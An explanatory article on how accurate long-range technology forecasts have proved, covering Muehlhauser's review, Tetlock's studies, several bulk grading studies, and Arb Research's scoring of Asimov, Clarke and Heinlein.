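# How accurate have long-range technology forecasts and futurists' predictions been?

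## Why old forecasts are hard to grade: Muehlhauser's 2019 review

A long-range technology forecast is a statement about what machines, techniques or sources of energy people will have ten or more years later. Government agencies commission such forecasts, companies and charitable funders use them to plan, and futurists (people known for describing the future broadly) publish them in books. Many forecasts from the 1960s and 1970s were about the year 2000, so researchers have since been able to count how many came true. The share they found correct ranges from 3% to 86%, sometimes for the same person, and much of the spread comes from how they counted.

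Most arguments about whether anyone can foresee technology decades ahead have relied on selected examples rather than counts of successes and failures. Muehlhauser observed in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that writers who think such forecasting is possible list a few old forecasts that look prescient, while those who think it impossible list a few that failed badly. In *Prediction in International Relations Is Hard, Sometimes* (2023), the political scientist Paul Poast contrasts John Maynard Keynes's grim and largely accurate 1919 warning about the Treaty of Versailles with population forecasts, which have gone wrong over decades despite good data and great effort. Even when such examples are accurate, they don't show how often forecasts succeed, because they leave out the forecasts that were neither brilliant nor ridiculous, and with enough forecasts in print, a few will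 look prescient by luck alone.

The natural remedy is to grade every resolved forecast from a source, meaning every one whose date has passed and whose truth someone can judge. The share judged correct is the hit rate, which is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose two people each make ten forecasts and get five right. Their hit rates are identical, but they may differ in calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If the first person said "50% likely" every time, their calibration was perfect. If the second said "90% likely" every time, they should have gotten nine right, so their calibration was off by 40 percentage points.

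A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated on coin tosses without having any insight. To test for insight, a grader needs to compare the forecasts with a baseline, which is a simple method of answering the same questions, such as extending a trend or guessing at random. The grader also has to keep track of the horizon, the time between making a forecast and the date it is about, because a good record on one-year forecasts may be little evidence of accuracy at twenty years.

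### Seven obstacles

Luke Muehlhauser worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, and wanted to know how far it should rely on forecasts with horizons of ten years or more. Ideally he would have run experiments with many methods and many kinds of question, but each would have taken at least a decade to produce results. He looked instead for studies that had graded old forecasts in bulk. He found a few, including Albright's of 2002 and Fye and colleagues' of 2013, and paid for another, which Mullins completed in 2018. He mainly found that it is difficult to learn much of value from any of these studies, and he gave seven reasons.

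Vague wording is the most visible problem. A 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be graded. The measured figure was about 370, so the forecast was close but false as written. A 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" for information retrieval would be in use between 1971 and 1991 is harder to grade. Computer networks grew steadily from the late 1960s onward, so the forecast came true in quite different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people, and the wording doesn't settle which.

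Muehlhauser describes a partial solution in the notes that Open Philanthropy published with the review: the forecaster can name a judge in advance and forecast the judge's verdict. The forecasting site Metaculus did this for a question on whether certain "low-energy nuclear reaction" devices would prove effective before 2019. It named two people to decide, with three physicists in reserve in case they disagreed. This is a lot of work for one question, and nobody can do it retroactively for a forecast from 1964.

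Some forecasts are precise but still can't be checked in practice. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000. The graders found two sources for the true number, but the sources disagreed substantially, and one counted from age 15. Poast adds that good theories tend to yield conditional forecasts, a difficulty missing from Muehlhauser's list. In 1990 the prominent international relations scholar John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to large-scale war, and critics have counted this as a failure. But his first footnote made the argument depend on NATO dissolving, and NATO expanded instead. Poast calls the forecast "quite accurate", but a careful grader would leave it out because its condition was never met and events did not test it.

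A grader can deal with vagueness and missing data by discarding the affected forecasts, though this leaves a smaller and possibly unrepresentative sample. Missing probabilities are a worse problem because they affect the forecasts that remain. Most old forecasts don't say how confident the forecaster was, or use only words like "possibly" and "likely", which people use for very different odds. Muehlhauser repeats a story from Tetlock and Gardner's book *Superforecasting*. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the Bay of Pigs invasion had a "fair chance", and the man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant three to one against.

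The lack of a baseline is just as serious a problem, since anyone can build a good record with easy forecasts, such as that the world's population in ten years will exceed five billion. To judge how hard a set of questions was, a grader would want to compare the forecasts with a poll of educated people at the time or a simple extension of the trend. Those comparisons rarely exist. Random guessing can serve as a baseline instead, but only for questions with a fixed list of answers, which few old forecasts had.

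Muehlhauser's other three reasons are about what anyone could learn from even a sound hit rate. First, forecasters had weak or unclear incentives to be accurate. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent long-range studies ever went back to check them, and forecasters who expect no check have little reason to take care. Second, hardly any study had a design, such as a randomised trial, that could show why one method did better than another. Third, it was doubtful how much the record of other people's forecasts applied to Open Philanthropy's own. Its staff wrote theirs quickly while filling in a grant template, often in imprecise terms, but many had done hours of calibration training, which few earlier forecasters are likely to have had.

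### Tetlock's studies of political judgment

In Muehlhauser's view, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work came closest to escaping these problems. For the project behind his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock asked specialists for probabilities on questions about some sixty countries, such as whether the governing party would keep its majority, whether growth would speed up, and whether borders would expand, shrink or stay put. The specialists knew their forecasts would be checked. The possible answers to each question covered every case without overlapping, so Tetlock could grade the forecasts and compare them with those of a "dart-throwing chimp", which would get a three-way question right a third of the time.

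Some of the project's questions looked 10 or 25 years ahead, but by 2005 only a few of the 10-year forecasts had come due. The book's "long-term" results are mostly for horizons of three to five years, compared with one to two years for "short-term" results. Summing up these results later, Tetlock wrote that "the accuracy of expert predictions declined toward chance five years out", and others have used the line to argue that long-range forecasting is hopeless.

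The measured decline was smaller than that. On Tetlock's calibration scale, a score of .01 means that stated probabilities missed the actual frequencies by about 10 percentage points on average, and .04 means about 20. Experts scored .023 at short horizons and .026 at long ones, or roughly 15 and 16 points. Their discrimination score, which measures how much of the variation in outcomes the forecasts captured, fell from .027 to .021, or from about 16% of the variation to about 13%. For specialists forecasting outside their own field, discrimination fell less, from .023 to .021, and calibration improved slightly at longer horizons. Accuracy did move slightly toward chance, but experts were not far above chance to begin with. They captured only about a sixth of the variation at one or two years, so the small decline is no evidence that their five-year forecasts were good.

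Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project also shows how accuracy changes with horizon, though most of its questions ran for only one to six months. Accuracy here is measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary participants did roughly no better than chance. "Superforecasters", the project's name for its top scorers, did substantially better, and they were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Muehlhauser thought this at least compatible with a slow decline over longer periods, but that extrapolates far beyond data that stop at one year. The measured change in accuracy also depends on how the questions are worded. A question that asks whether something will happen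 *by* a given date gets easier as the date approaches because most of the period is already over.

### The 25-year forecasts

The longest-range of Tetlock's original forecasts that anyone could grade came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They credit Muehlhauser's prodding in the acknowledgements, and Open Philanthropy paid for part of the work.

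Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988, four of them specialists in nuclear weapons or their spread. Another 34 took part in 1997, of whom 11 were proliferation specialists and nine had written on secession, civil war or border disputes. In both years, forecasters estimated the probability that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 forecasters also answered 40 questions about secessions and border changes. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and gave probabilities in steps of 10 percentage points. Because most of the events were improbable, 65% of answers were zero.

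The researchers used the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores .25. Overconfidence worsens the score, so the forecaster from the earlier example who said 90% and was right half the time would average .41. The researchers compared the forecasts with two baselines. One predicted no change at all, and the other gave every case a probability equal to how often change turned out to occur, which nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997.

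| Questions and horizon | Always "no change" | Actual frequency | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | .02 | .02 | .03 | .02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | .10 | .09 | .06 | .03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | .12 | .10 | .08 | .05 |
| Borders, 5 years | .10 | .09 | .06 | .06 |
| Borders, 10 years | .13 | .11 | .07 | .07 |
| Borders, 25 years | .23 | .17 | .15 | .15 |

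At 25 years, experts and non-experts still beat both baselines on nuclear weapons and borders. Expertise helped with nuclear weapons but made no difference with borders. In their 25-year forecasts, proliferation experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9% to the rest, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%.

A simple hit rate would have hidden most of this. If a forecast counts as correct when it falls on the right side of 50%, the proliferation experts were right 96% of the time and the non-experts 94%. But changes were so rare that always answering "no" would have been right about 92% of the time. On borders, both groups were right about 90% of the time, compared with 85% for always answering "no". Poast takes the high rates as a sign that the forecasters performed well, and they did, though not as well as a 90% hit rate suggests.

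The proliferation result rests on only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, two of which count twice because the researchers asked about them in both years. When Tetlock and his co-authors recalculated the scores as if Iran had also gone nuclear, the experts still did better. They acknowledge that they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters "a sporting chance", and that the samples were small and the schedule rushed. The questions were also about politics. Although nuclear weapons are a technology, they were more than forty years old by 1988, so the forecasters had to judge which governments would build and test them rather than foresee an invention.

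In *Exploring the Limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) restated the results as AUC. Between the 5-year and the 25-year forecasts, accuracy on nuclear proliferation fell from 0.98 to 0.97 for experts and from 0.93 to 0.89 for non-experts, while accuracy on borders fell from 0.86 to 0.75. They favour the political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation that long-range forecasting works where causes operate regularly. A country that wants a bomb has to meet a fairly short list of conditions that specialists know, whereas borders change in too many ways for such a list to help.

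When Muehlhauser's review appeared, several readers objected that "is long-range forecasting feasible?" is too general a question to have an answer. A comment on the Open Philanthropy page points out that the Sun will almost certainly exist in ten years, while nobody can say how a coin tossed then will land. An average over all possible questions would require a list of every fact about the future and some way of weighting them, so the choice of questions determines a good part of the result. Other readers thought this objection was too pessimistic, since people care about only a small subset of possible questions and could sort those by type and measure accuracy for each type. Tetlock's comparison of bombs and borders does this for two types, but it doesn't show where technology would fall.

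According to the acknowledgements in Tetlock's 2005 book, the last of the project's forecasts come due by 2026, though some of the 1997 answers about nuclear war extend to 2097. There seems to have been no further grading after these two articles, since Tetlock's *Vita*, which has citation counts from March 2026, lists none.

A newer tournament does include technology, but so far it has results only at short horizons. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock also works, collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and subject experts on threats to humanity, and 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have now resolved. The institute's *What Did Forecasters Get Right and Wrong in the Largest Existential Risk Forecasting Tournament?* reports that individual participants easily beat a sample of the educated public but lost to two simple baselines, predicting no change and extending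 the current trend. The median forecast probably beat the no-change baseline but did not beat the trend.

Forecasters erred in both directions on technology. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance, and subject experts an 8.6% chance, of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Participants who did well on these questions held no distinctive views about risks over the rest of the century, so short-range skill has not yet helped identify whose long-range forecasts to trust. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030.

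## Studies that graded technology forecasts in bulk

Tetlock's forecasters mostly answered questions about politics. The hit rates people quote for technology forecasts come largely from four studies published between 2002 and 2018, whose overall figures range from about 35% to 76%. In all four, researchers took published forecasts and had to decide afterwards what would count as a hit.

### The hundred innovations of *The Year 2000*

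In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the best-known works of professional futurism. It lists 100 technical innovations that they called "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright recruited eight people with scientific backgrounds in industry and universities to rate every item on the list.

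Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes the five-point scale. A 1 ("Bingo") meant a remarkable prediction that had materialised, and a 2 ("Okay") meant a good one that had materialised. A 3 meant "not yet", a 4 "just wrong", and a 5 that the panelist wondered what the authors had been thinking. Albright averaged each forecast's eight ratings and counted it as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45 of the 100 forecasts passed. The rule is a little odd because a forecast could pass even if half the panel thought it had not come true, since four 1s and four 3s average 2.

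The top-rated forecasts included pervasive business use of computers, direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and cheap high-capacity communication, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". Human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst. When Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields, about 80% of those in computers and communication were correct, and no other field exceeded 50%. He attributes this to steady improvements and falling costs in these technologies that had already begun by 1967 and continued afterward.

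How bad 45% is depends partly on how sure Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that for each item one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely to arrive before 2000, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates." Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 to come true, which would make them hugely overconfident. He considers a milder reading, that they gave most of the items a 65% to 90% chance, but rejects it because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%, so anything on the more likely list should have had a chance above 83%.

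This treats a loose phrase as exact odds. Kahn and Wiener also wrote that their book was not an attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future, though Muehlhauser thinks that disclaimer applies to their broad scenarios rather than to this list. His conclusion about overconfidence doesn't depend on the exact odds, since 45% is too low for any ordinary meaning of "very likely".

Holden Karnofsky, a former co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, draws a different lesson from the same result in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He agrees that past forecasters were overconfident, and suspects that this was partly because few people at the time expressed uncertainty in numbers. But he thinks they could make interesting forecasts that had a reasonable chance of being right, with hit rates of 40% to 50%.

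The two readings are compatible, because Muehlhauser's is about calibration and Karnofsky's is about skill. But Karnofsky's depends on how surprising the correct forecasts were in 1967, and nobody polled experts about the list at the time. Albright's explanation also weakens Karnofsky's reading somewhat, because if the computing forecasts did well by following a visible trend, someone who simply extended that trend might have gotten many of them right too.

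### Forecasts as predicted dates

Albright's panel judged whether an innovation had arrived by the end of the century. In 2011 a team at the Tauri Group, an analysis firm working for the US Department of Defense, also checked whether technologies had arrived on time, using about 300 old forecasts. The project led to Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. The team reduced each forecast to an event and a year, and counted it as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of that year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003.

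Few old forecasts give such a precise date, so for a larger follow-up in 2012 the firm wrote a lexicon for translating their wording. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) includes an updated version. "Soon" means one to five years. "In the next ten years" becomes a range of dates, which the analysts evaluate at its midpoint. "Likely" and "probably" become "will", while "may" and "could" disqualify a forecast. "By the year 2000" becomes "in 2000", so a 1967 forecast that a technology would exist by 2000 could be graded wrong because the technology already existed in 1980.

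Fye and colleagues tested whether nine attributes of a forecast, including its method, its horizon, the maturity of the technology and the type of publication, were related to its accuracy. Only method and horizon had a statistically significant influence. Quantitative methods, such as extending a numerical trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones. Expert forecasts, however, included the most events that eventually happened, whether or not they happened on time. They conclude that experts are best at predicting *if* something will occur and quantitative methods at predicting *when*. The difference could also arise because the two groups forecast different things, since trend methods need a quantity that has been measured for years and experts can forecast whatever they like.

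Longer-range forecasts were much less accurate. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that accuracy in the 2013 paper was 38% to 39% for horizons of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones. They add that Fye and colleagues removed forecasts with horizons above 20 years as outliers, so the 14% covers only horizons of 11 to 20 years. The 2012 follow-up covered a larger sample of 1,055 verified forecasts, according to a summary by New Space Economy, a site about the space industry. Forecasts with short horizons and those based on numerical trends were the most accurate there too.

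### How to guess a date at random

The 14% figure has also drawn attention outside the forecasting literature. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, a philosophy article about whether anyone can predict effects on the far future, quotes Fye and colleagues' conclusion that long-term forecasts had "a worse success rate than a random guess". What that comparison means depends on how a random guess at a date is defined.

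Mullins, one of the authors of the 2013 paper, reused the team's statistical tests in 2018 and set out the arithmetic for the later study. It starts from a window of 59 years, made up of the longest horizon in the data (36 years) and the largest error that Mullins kept (23 years). The event is equally likely to fall in any of those years. For a forecast with a horizon of *t* years, the 30% margin covers the predicted year and 0.3*t* years on each side, so the chance of success is

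(1 + 0.6*t*) / 59

The figure is 12% for a ten-year forecast and 38% for a 36-year one. The average over all horizons from 1 to 36 years is 21%, which served as the baseline for the 2018 study.

Muehlhauser wrote that he did not find the random guess in either study convincing. He thought such a baseline needs a fixed list of possible answers, which the question "When will this happen?" lacks. The team therefore had to choose a window of years. Its 59-year window gives a success rate of 21% for random guessing, but a 100-year window would give 12%. The comparison is also unfair to real forecasters, because the calculation assumes that the event will happen within the window, while forecasters are marked wrong whenever they predict something that never happens.

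So a score below the guess is poor evidence that long-range forecasters did worse than someone who knew nothing. The fall from 38% to 14% is better evidence that accuracy really declined as forecasts got longer, since the rule allowed longer forecasts more years of error.

### The follow-up that Open Philanthropy commissioned

Open Philanthropy paid for the 2018 study to find out whether the earlier results held for subjects other than technology. Muehlhauser chose 17 documents whose authors seemed to have put serious effort into forecasting at least ten years ahead, including *The Year 2000*, the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth* and the first assessment report of the UN's climate panel. Mullins's team dropped one that only cited other people's forecasts and extracted 769 forecasts from the rest. Analysts at the firm, by then called Bryce Space and Technology, looked up what had happened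 and were able to judge 435 of them by the same 30% rule. They counted 152 successes, or 35%. The rate was 37% for the 128 technology forecasts, 41% for demographics and less than 20% for the economy.

This time accuracy didn't fall as the horizon lengthened. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. But the rule allows a ten-year forecast to be off by three years in either direction and a 30-year forecast by nine. By Mullins's formula, guessing would succeed 12% of the time at ten years and between 23% and 38% of the time at horizons of 21 to 36 years. If that formula is a fair measure of guessing, the ten-year forecasts did much better than guesses, but the longest-range ones may have done no better.

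A more basic problem was that the team read every forecast as "event X will first occur in about year Y". Muehlhauser gives several examples in the notes to his 2019 review, published by Open Philanthropy. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space tracking stations in California, Spain and Australia would have in 1985. It didn't say when the stations would first have them, but the team marked it as wrong by 13 years because the stations already had them in 1972.

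Another forecast, made in 1978, was that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be in registered employment in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call a near miss. The analysts counted it as a failure because the share had reached 55% in 1985, five years early, and their rule allowed an error of 3.6 years. Negative forecasts, such as one that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, predict no event whose date could be checked. Mullins wrote in an appendix that the data contained no negative forecasts, but this one was in the spreadsheet.

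Mullins concluded that all the methods did better than a random guess, but the results don't support this for expert forecasts, which succeeded only 17% of the time, compared with 21% for the guess. The test looked for evidence that a method was worse than guessing. It did not find enough in the 58 expert forecasts, and Mullins treated this as a sign that experts were better.

Mullins also found that trend analysis beat expert opinion, but nearly all of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer. Some of the report's forecasts were hard to interpret. One was that the military would be using a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984, and the closest match the analysts could find was the bazooka, introduced in 1942. The low score may reflect this one report more than expert opinion in general.

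Muehlhauser had expected the study to share several limits of the 2013 paper, and he found more when it was finished. In his notes, he advises against drawing "major substantive conclusions" from it. He thought it might still be useful as a collection of forecasts that someone could regrade with other methods.

### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti, who both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, found a far higher hit rate. They searched for publications from 1990 to 2000 about warfare in 2020 and extracted 81 statements from five sources: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, the findings of an Army project, and Ralph Peters's novel *The War in 2020*. They left out statements that were too vague to grade and removed caveats from the rest, so that "X may be available by 2020 if research goes well" became "X will be available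 by 2020".

Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements, each skipping subjects outside their expertise. Kott and Perconti had them use the Defense Department's scale of technology readiness rather than judge whether armies had adopted a technology, since adoption depends on politics and wars as well as on engineering. A forecast counted as entirely true if a system anywhere in the world had reached level 8 of 9, meaning that someone had built it and it had passed its tests, or if it was on sale or in experimental use. Graders could give partial credit, and most of those who rated the forecast that a combat aircraft would use tilting rotors gave it half a point. When graders disagreed, Kott and Perconti went with the prevailing view and gave extra weight to those who knew the field best.

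The average score was 0.76. If every statement that scored at least half a point counts as correct, 81% were correct. Kott and Perconti also report that 89% of the statements pointed to an area where research had advanced and was still receiving funding. A forecast of a weapon that nobody has managed to build can meet this standard, so the 89% figure measures whether the forecasts were a useful guide to research rather than whether they came true.

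A few of the misses behind the 76% may have become hits since the paper appeared in 2018, two years before the forecasts were due. But the list also contains forecasts that nearly contradict each other. O'Hanlon expected no laser weapons on ground or air platforms, while two other sources expected an airborne laser able to destroy aircraft, so at least one of these forecasts was likely to count as a hit whatever happened. Kott and Perconti also acknowledge that they did not count the important technologies that all their forecasters failed to mention.

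Karnofsky quotes overall accuracy rates of 76% and 37% for two papers that he links to without naming. The 76% comes from Kott and Perconti. The 37% most likely comes from Fye and colleagues, because it is close to the 38% to 39% they found for shorter horizons and Muehlhauser's review cites no other study that fits as well. (Mullins's rate for technology is also 37%, but the overall rate in that study is 35%.) If so, the 37% is weak evidence about long-range forecasting, because an overall rate so close to the short-range one means that only a small number of the forecasts looked more than ten years ahead, where the rate was 14%.

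### Why the rates can't be ranked

Military forecasters have the highest score, but these figures don't reliably rank forecasters because the studies define success differently. Suppose someone in 1996 forecast a robotic scout vehicle for 2020, and a working one went on sale in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count this forecast as entirely true. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure, because under the 30% rule the vehicle had to appear between 2013 and 2027.

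| What happened | Albright | Fye and colleagues; Mullins | Kott and Perconti |
|---|---|---|---|
| It arrived in half the predicted time | Hit | Miss | Hit |
| It arrived late, by a fifth of the horizon | Miss | Hit | Miss or partial credit |
| A tested system exists but nobody uses it | Up to the panel | Depends on the wording | Hit |
| Half of the forecast came true | Up to the panel | Miss | Partial credit |

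Two of the studies graded forecasts from *The Year 2000*. Albright's panel judged that about 45% of the book's 100 innovations were correct, while Mullins's team found that 12 of the 32 forecasts it checked were correct, or 38%. The studies used different grading rules, and their samples also differed because Mullins's included forecasts about population and the labour force. The gap therefore has no single explanation, even though both studies graded the same book.

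Comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons between studies, because the same people graded all the forecasts by the same rule. Three teams, using different rules and different forecasts, each found that forecasts about computing and related technologies were more accurate than others. Albright found this in forecasts from 1967. Fye and colleagues found it for computers and for autonomous or robotic technologies, though they could not explain why from their data. Kott and Perconti's scores averaged 0.87 for sensing, cyber and command systems and 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles. None of the teams measured how hard the forecasts were, so computing may have been easier to foresee, or its forecasters may have made safer claims.

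Differences in difficulty are also the main obstacle to comparing the overall rates, as Karnofsky says of the 76% and the 37%. Kott and Perconti describe their result as broadly consistent with a study of mental health care, in which 13 of 18 forecasts made in 1981 (72%) proved right 30 years later. Each of those forecasts said whether or not a scenario would occur, so tossing a coin would have gotten about nine right. Nobody knows how many of the 81 military forecasts an ordinary reader of defence news in the 1990s would have gotten right.

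## Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein: Arb Research's grading and Karnofsky's verdict

In 2022 Arb Research, a small consultancy, tried to measure how hard each forecast had been, which the earlier studies had left out. The work was commissioned by Karnofsky, who argues that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. A common reply to this argument, which he takes from the economist Tyler Cowen, is to ask how well past thinkers predicted the future, without selecting those famous for having been right.

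Karnofsky therefore looked for people who had put some thought into forecasts somewhat like today's forecasts about AI, but whose fame didn't depend on the forecasts' accuracy. He vaguely remembered that science fiction had a "Big Three", searched for the phrase, and took the names that came up: Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He says he has not discarded results from trying the same exercise on anyone else. Arb graded only their nonfiction, because the three men owed their fame to their stories.

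### How Arb graded the forecasts

Arb collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three authors' nonfiction, and found forecasts in them by text search and by reading. It dropped forecasts unrelated to technology and, with help from contractors, marked each of the rest as unambiguously right, unambiguously wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". The work took about eight weeks, and Arb offered readers $5 for each cell of its data they could show was wrong.

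Each forecast also received a difficulty rating from 1 to 5. A 1 meant the point was already generally known when the author made it, a 2 that experts agreed on it, and a 3 that it was speculative but on trend. A 4 was above trend or oddly detailed, and a 5 was "prescient, no trend to go off". The graders had to guess these ratings decades later, knowing how things had turned out, and hindsight can distort them in either direction. A correct forecast may look obvious to people who live with the result, or prescient because it came true. Gavin Leech, who led the work at Arb, recalled that he often smirked at a claim and then realised it was true under a different name.

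Most of the forecasts had no date. Arb generally gave these the average horizon of the same author's dated forecasts, which for Clarke was 37 years. For example, Clarke wrote in 1960 that "the time will certainly come" when surgeons operate on patients a world away. Arb assigned this forecast to 1997 and marked it wrong, noting in its data sheet that remote surgery is "rare and dodgy". Clarke set no deadline, so the forecast could still come true. Clarke also wrote that "we may one day have machines" that assemble solid objects from the atoms upwards, and Arb counted this as a correct forecast of 3D printing.

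Karnofsky did not ask Arb to record how confident Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were in their forecasts, so the study gives no information about their calibration. He was more interested in whether they could make forecasts that were both surprising and correct.

### What the marks add up to

Karnofsky's main figures cover forecasts with horizons of 30 years or more, including those whose horizons Arb filled in. "Difficult" here means a rating of 4 or 5.

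| Forecasts | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's hit rate | Hit rate if ambiguous forecasts and near misses count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov, all | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Asimov, difficult | 10 | 11 | 7 | 48% | 36% |
| Clarke, all | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Clarke, difficult | 14 | 10 | 4 | 58% | 50% |
| Heinlein, all | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |
| Heinlein, difficult | 1 | 16 | 1 | 6% | 6% |

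Karnofsky calculates the hit rate as the share of right forecasts among those marked right or wrong, leaving out ambiguous forecasts and near misses. Strict grading would also leave out ambiguous forecasts but would count near misses as wrong. Arb gave both the same mark, so the strict hit rate lies between the last two columns. The choice of method matters most for Asimov's forecasts about what technology would be able to do. Eleven were right, four were wrong and eight were ambiguous or near misses, which gives 73% by Karnofsky's method and 48% if the eight count as wrong.

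Asimov and Clarke had higher hit rates on difficult forecasts than on their forecasts overall, the opposite of what we would expect if the ratings measured difficulty well. This could be chance, since the samples are small, or graders may have been more likely to call a forecast prescient when they knew it had come true. Without the difficult forecasts, the three writers had similar hit rates, at 42% for Asimov and Heinlein and 45% for Clarke. Heinlein's overall record is poor because he got only one right of the 17 difficult forecasts that Arb could clearly mark.

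Karnofsky also reports results for only the difficult forecasts that are purely about technology and have a definite date. Only 25 of the 458 forecasts qualify: ten of Asimov's, 13 of Clarke's and two of Heinlein's. Asimov's hit rate in this group is 83%, based on five right and one wrong, and excludes four forecasts that were ambiguous or near misses.

In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 "only unmanned ships will have landed on Mars", with a crewed expedition in preparation. Arb marked this right, and Karnofsky was impressed. In the same piece Asimov wrongly expected that more and more land vehicles would hover just above the surface.

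Karnofsky was less impressed by Clarke's correct predictions, many of which amount to saying that progress won't be very exciting, and even less by Heinlein's. Some of Heinlein's were nearly certain in advance, such as the prediction that there would be no time travel. Heinlein also predicted in one piece that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that medicine would have conquered it, so one of the two was bound to be right.

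### "Fine", compared with what?

Karnofsky concludes that the track record looks "fine". He finds Asimov quite impressive, Clarke fairly solid and Heinlein unserious. He thinks the three could be called "mediocre" as a group, but not "hopeless". In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) similarly concludes that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

Karnofsky admits that no quantitative benchmark separates a good record from a bad one. He asks readers to look at the forecasts, judge how hard they were, and decide for themselves. The difficulty ratings help, but they don't provide a baseline, because nobody knows what share of level-4 forecasts an informed person of 1964 would have gotten right. One reader suggested checking what sceptics said at the time, which would come closer to a real comparison. Karnofsky is also a little generous to Asimov, rounding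 his 44% up to "about half" in the text and to 50% by the end.

### Disputes over the marks

Dan Luu, a software engineer who graded a different set of futurists in 2022, objected that Karnofsky had counted near misses as correct, which Luu would count as misses. He also thought that many of the statements marked "unambiguously right" were not forecasts. One is a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting, and another says that computers' ability to foster creativity "may well" be used to the fullest, which would be true whatever happened. Others say only that an existing trend, such as growing concern about pollution, will become more important. Luu would have left out the first two kinds, and he declined to score the third. He still expected the novelists to score much better than the futurists he had graded.

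Arb's own notes support much of this. Clarke's remark that people should start worrying about "a higher level of values" for military robots counts as right, although the grader called it "almost too vague to mean anything". The sheet also splits one 1986 sentence of Clarke's, about the jobs robots would hold by 2019, into separate forecasts. He was right about undersea explorers, construction workers, crime fighters and nuclear plant inspectors, and wrong about "cybernetic companions". Four correct forecasts therefore came from one idea, so the 325 forecasts attributed to Clarke provide less evidence than 325 independent forecasts would.

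Some of the doubtful marks lower the authors' scores. Arb marked Clarke's forecast of large-scale fish farming to feed a growing population as wrong, although fish farming was already an enormous industry by 2019. Arb also graded some fiction despite its rule against doing so. Clarke's 1986 book about life in 2019 includes scenes told as if from the future, and Arb counted as misses a character's "antideath hormone therapy" and a passing joke about teenagers in stolen flying cars.

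In the discussion under Karnofsky's post, readers disputed other marks. Heinlein predicted in 1949 that a giant radar net run by an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent, and Arb had marked this right. A reader pointed out that Heinlein meant central control of routine flights, which doesn't exist. Arb's data collector changed the mark to "ambiguous" and paid a bounty, though the reader thought the prediction should count as a miss.

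The same reader argued that Arb had been too harsh elsewhere. Heinlein wrote, also in 1949, that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years. Arb marked this wrong, although Sputnik's launch eight years later seems to confirm it. The data collector replied that the passage is about ordinary people retiring to the Moon, and kept the mark. They also disagreed about Heinlein's line that interplanetary travel was waiting at the front door, "C.O.D." (cash on delivery). The data collector took this to mean cheap commercial trips, while the reader took it to mean that the technology would be ready for any government willing to pay.

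People disputed Heinlein's record long before Arb graded it. In 1997, Justin Rye called his forecasts for 2000 laughably inaccurate, and the novelist John C. Wright disagreed in *Robert Heinlein' famous predictions*. Much of the disagreement is about what Heinlein meant, so more evidence about what happened by 2000 would not settle it.

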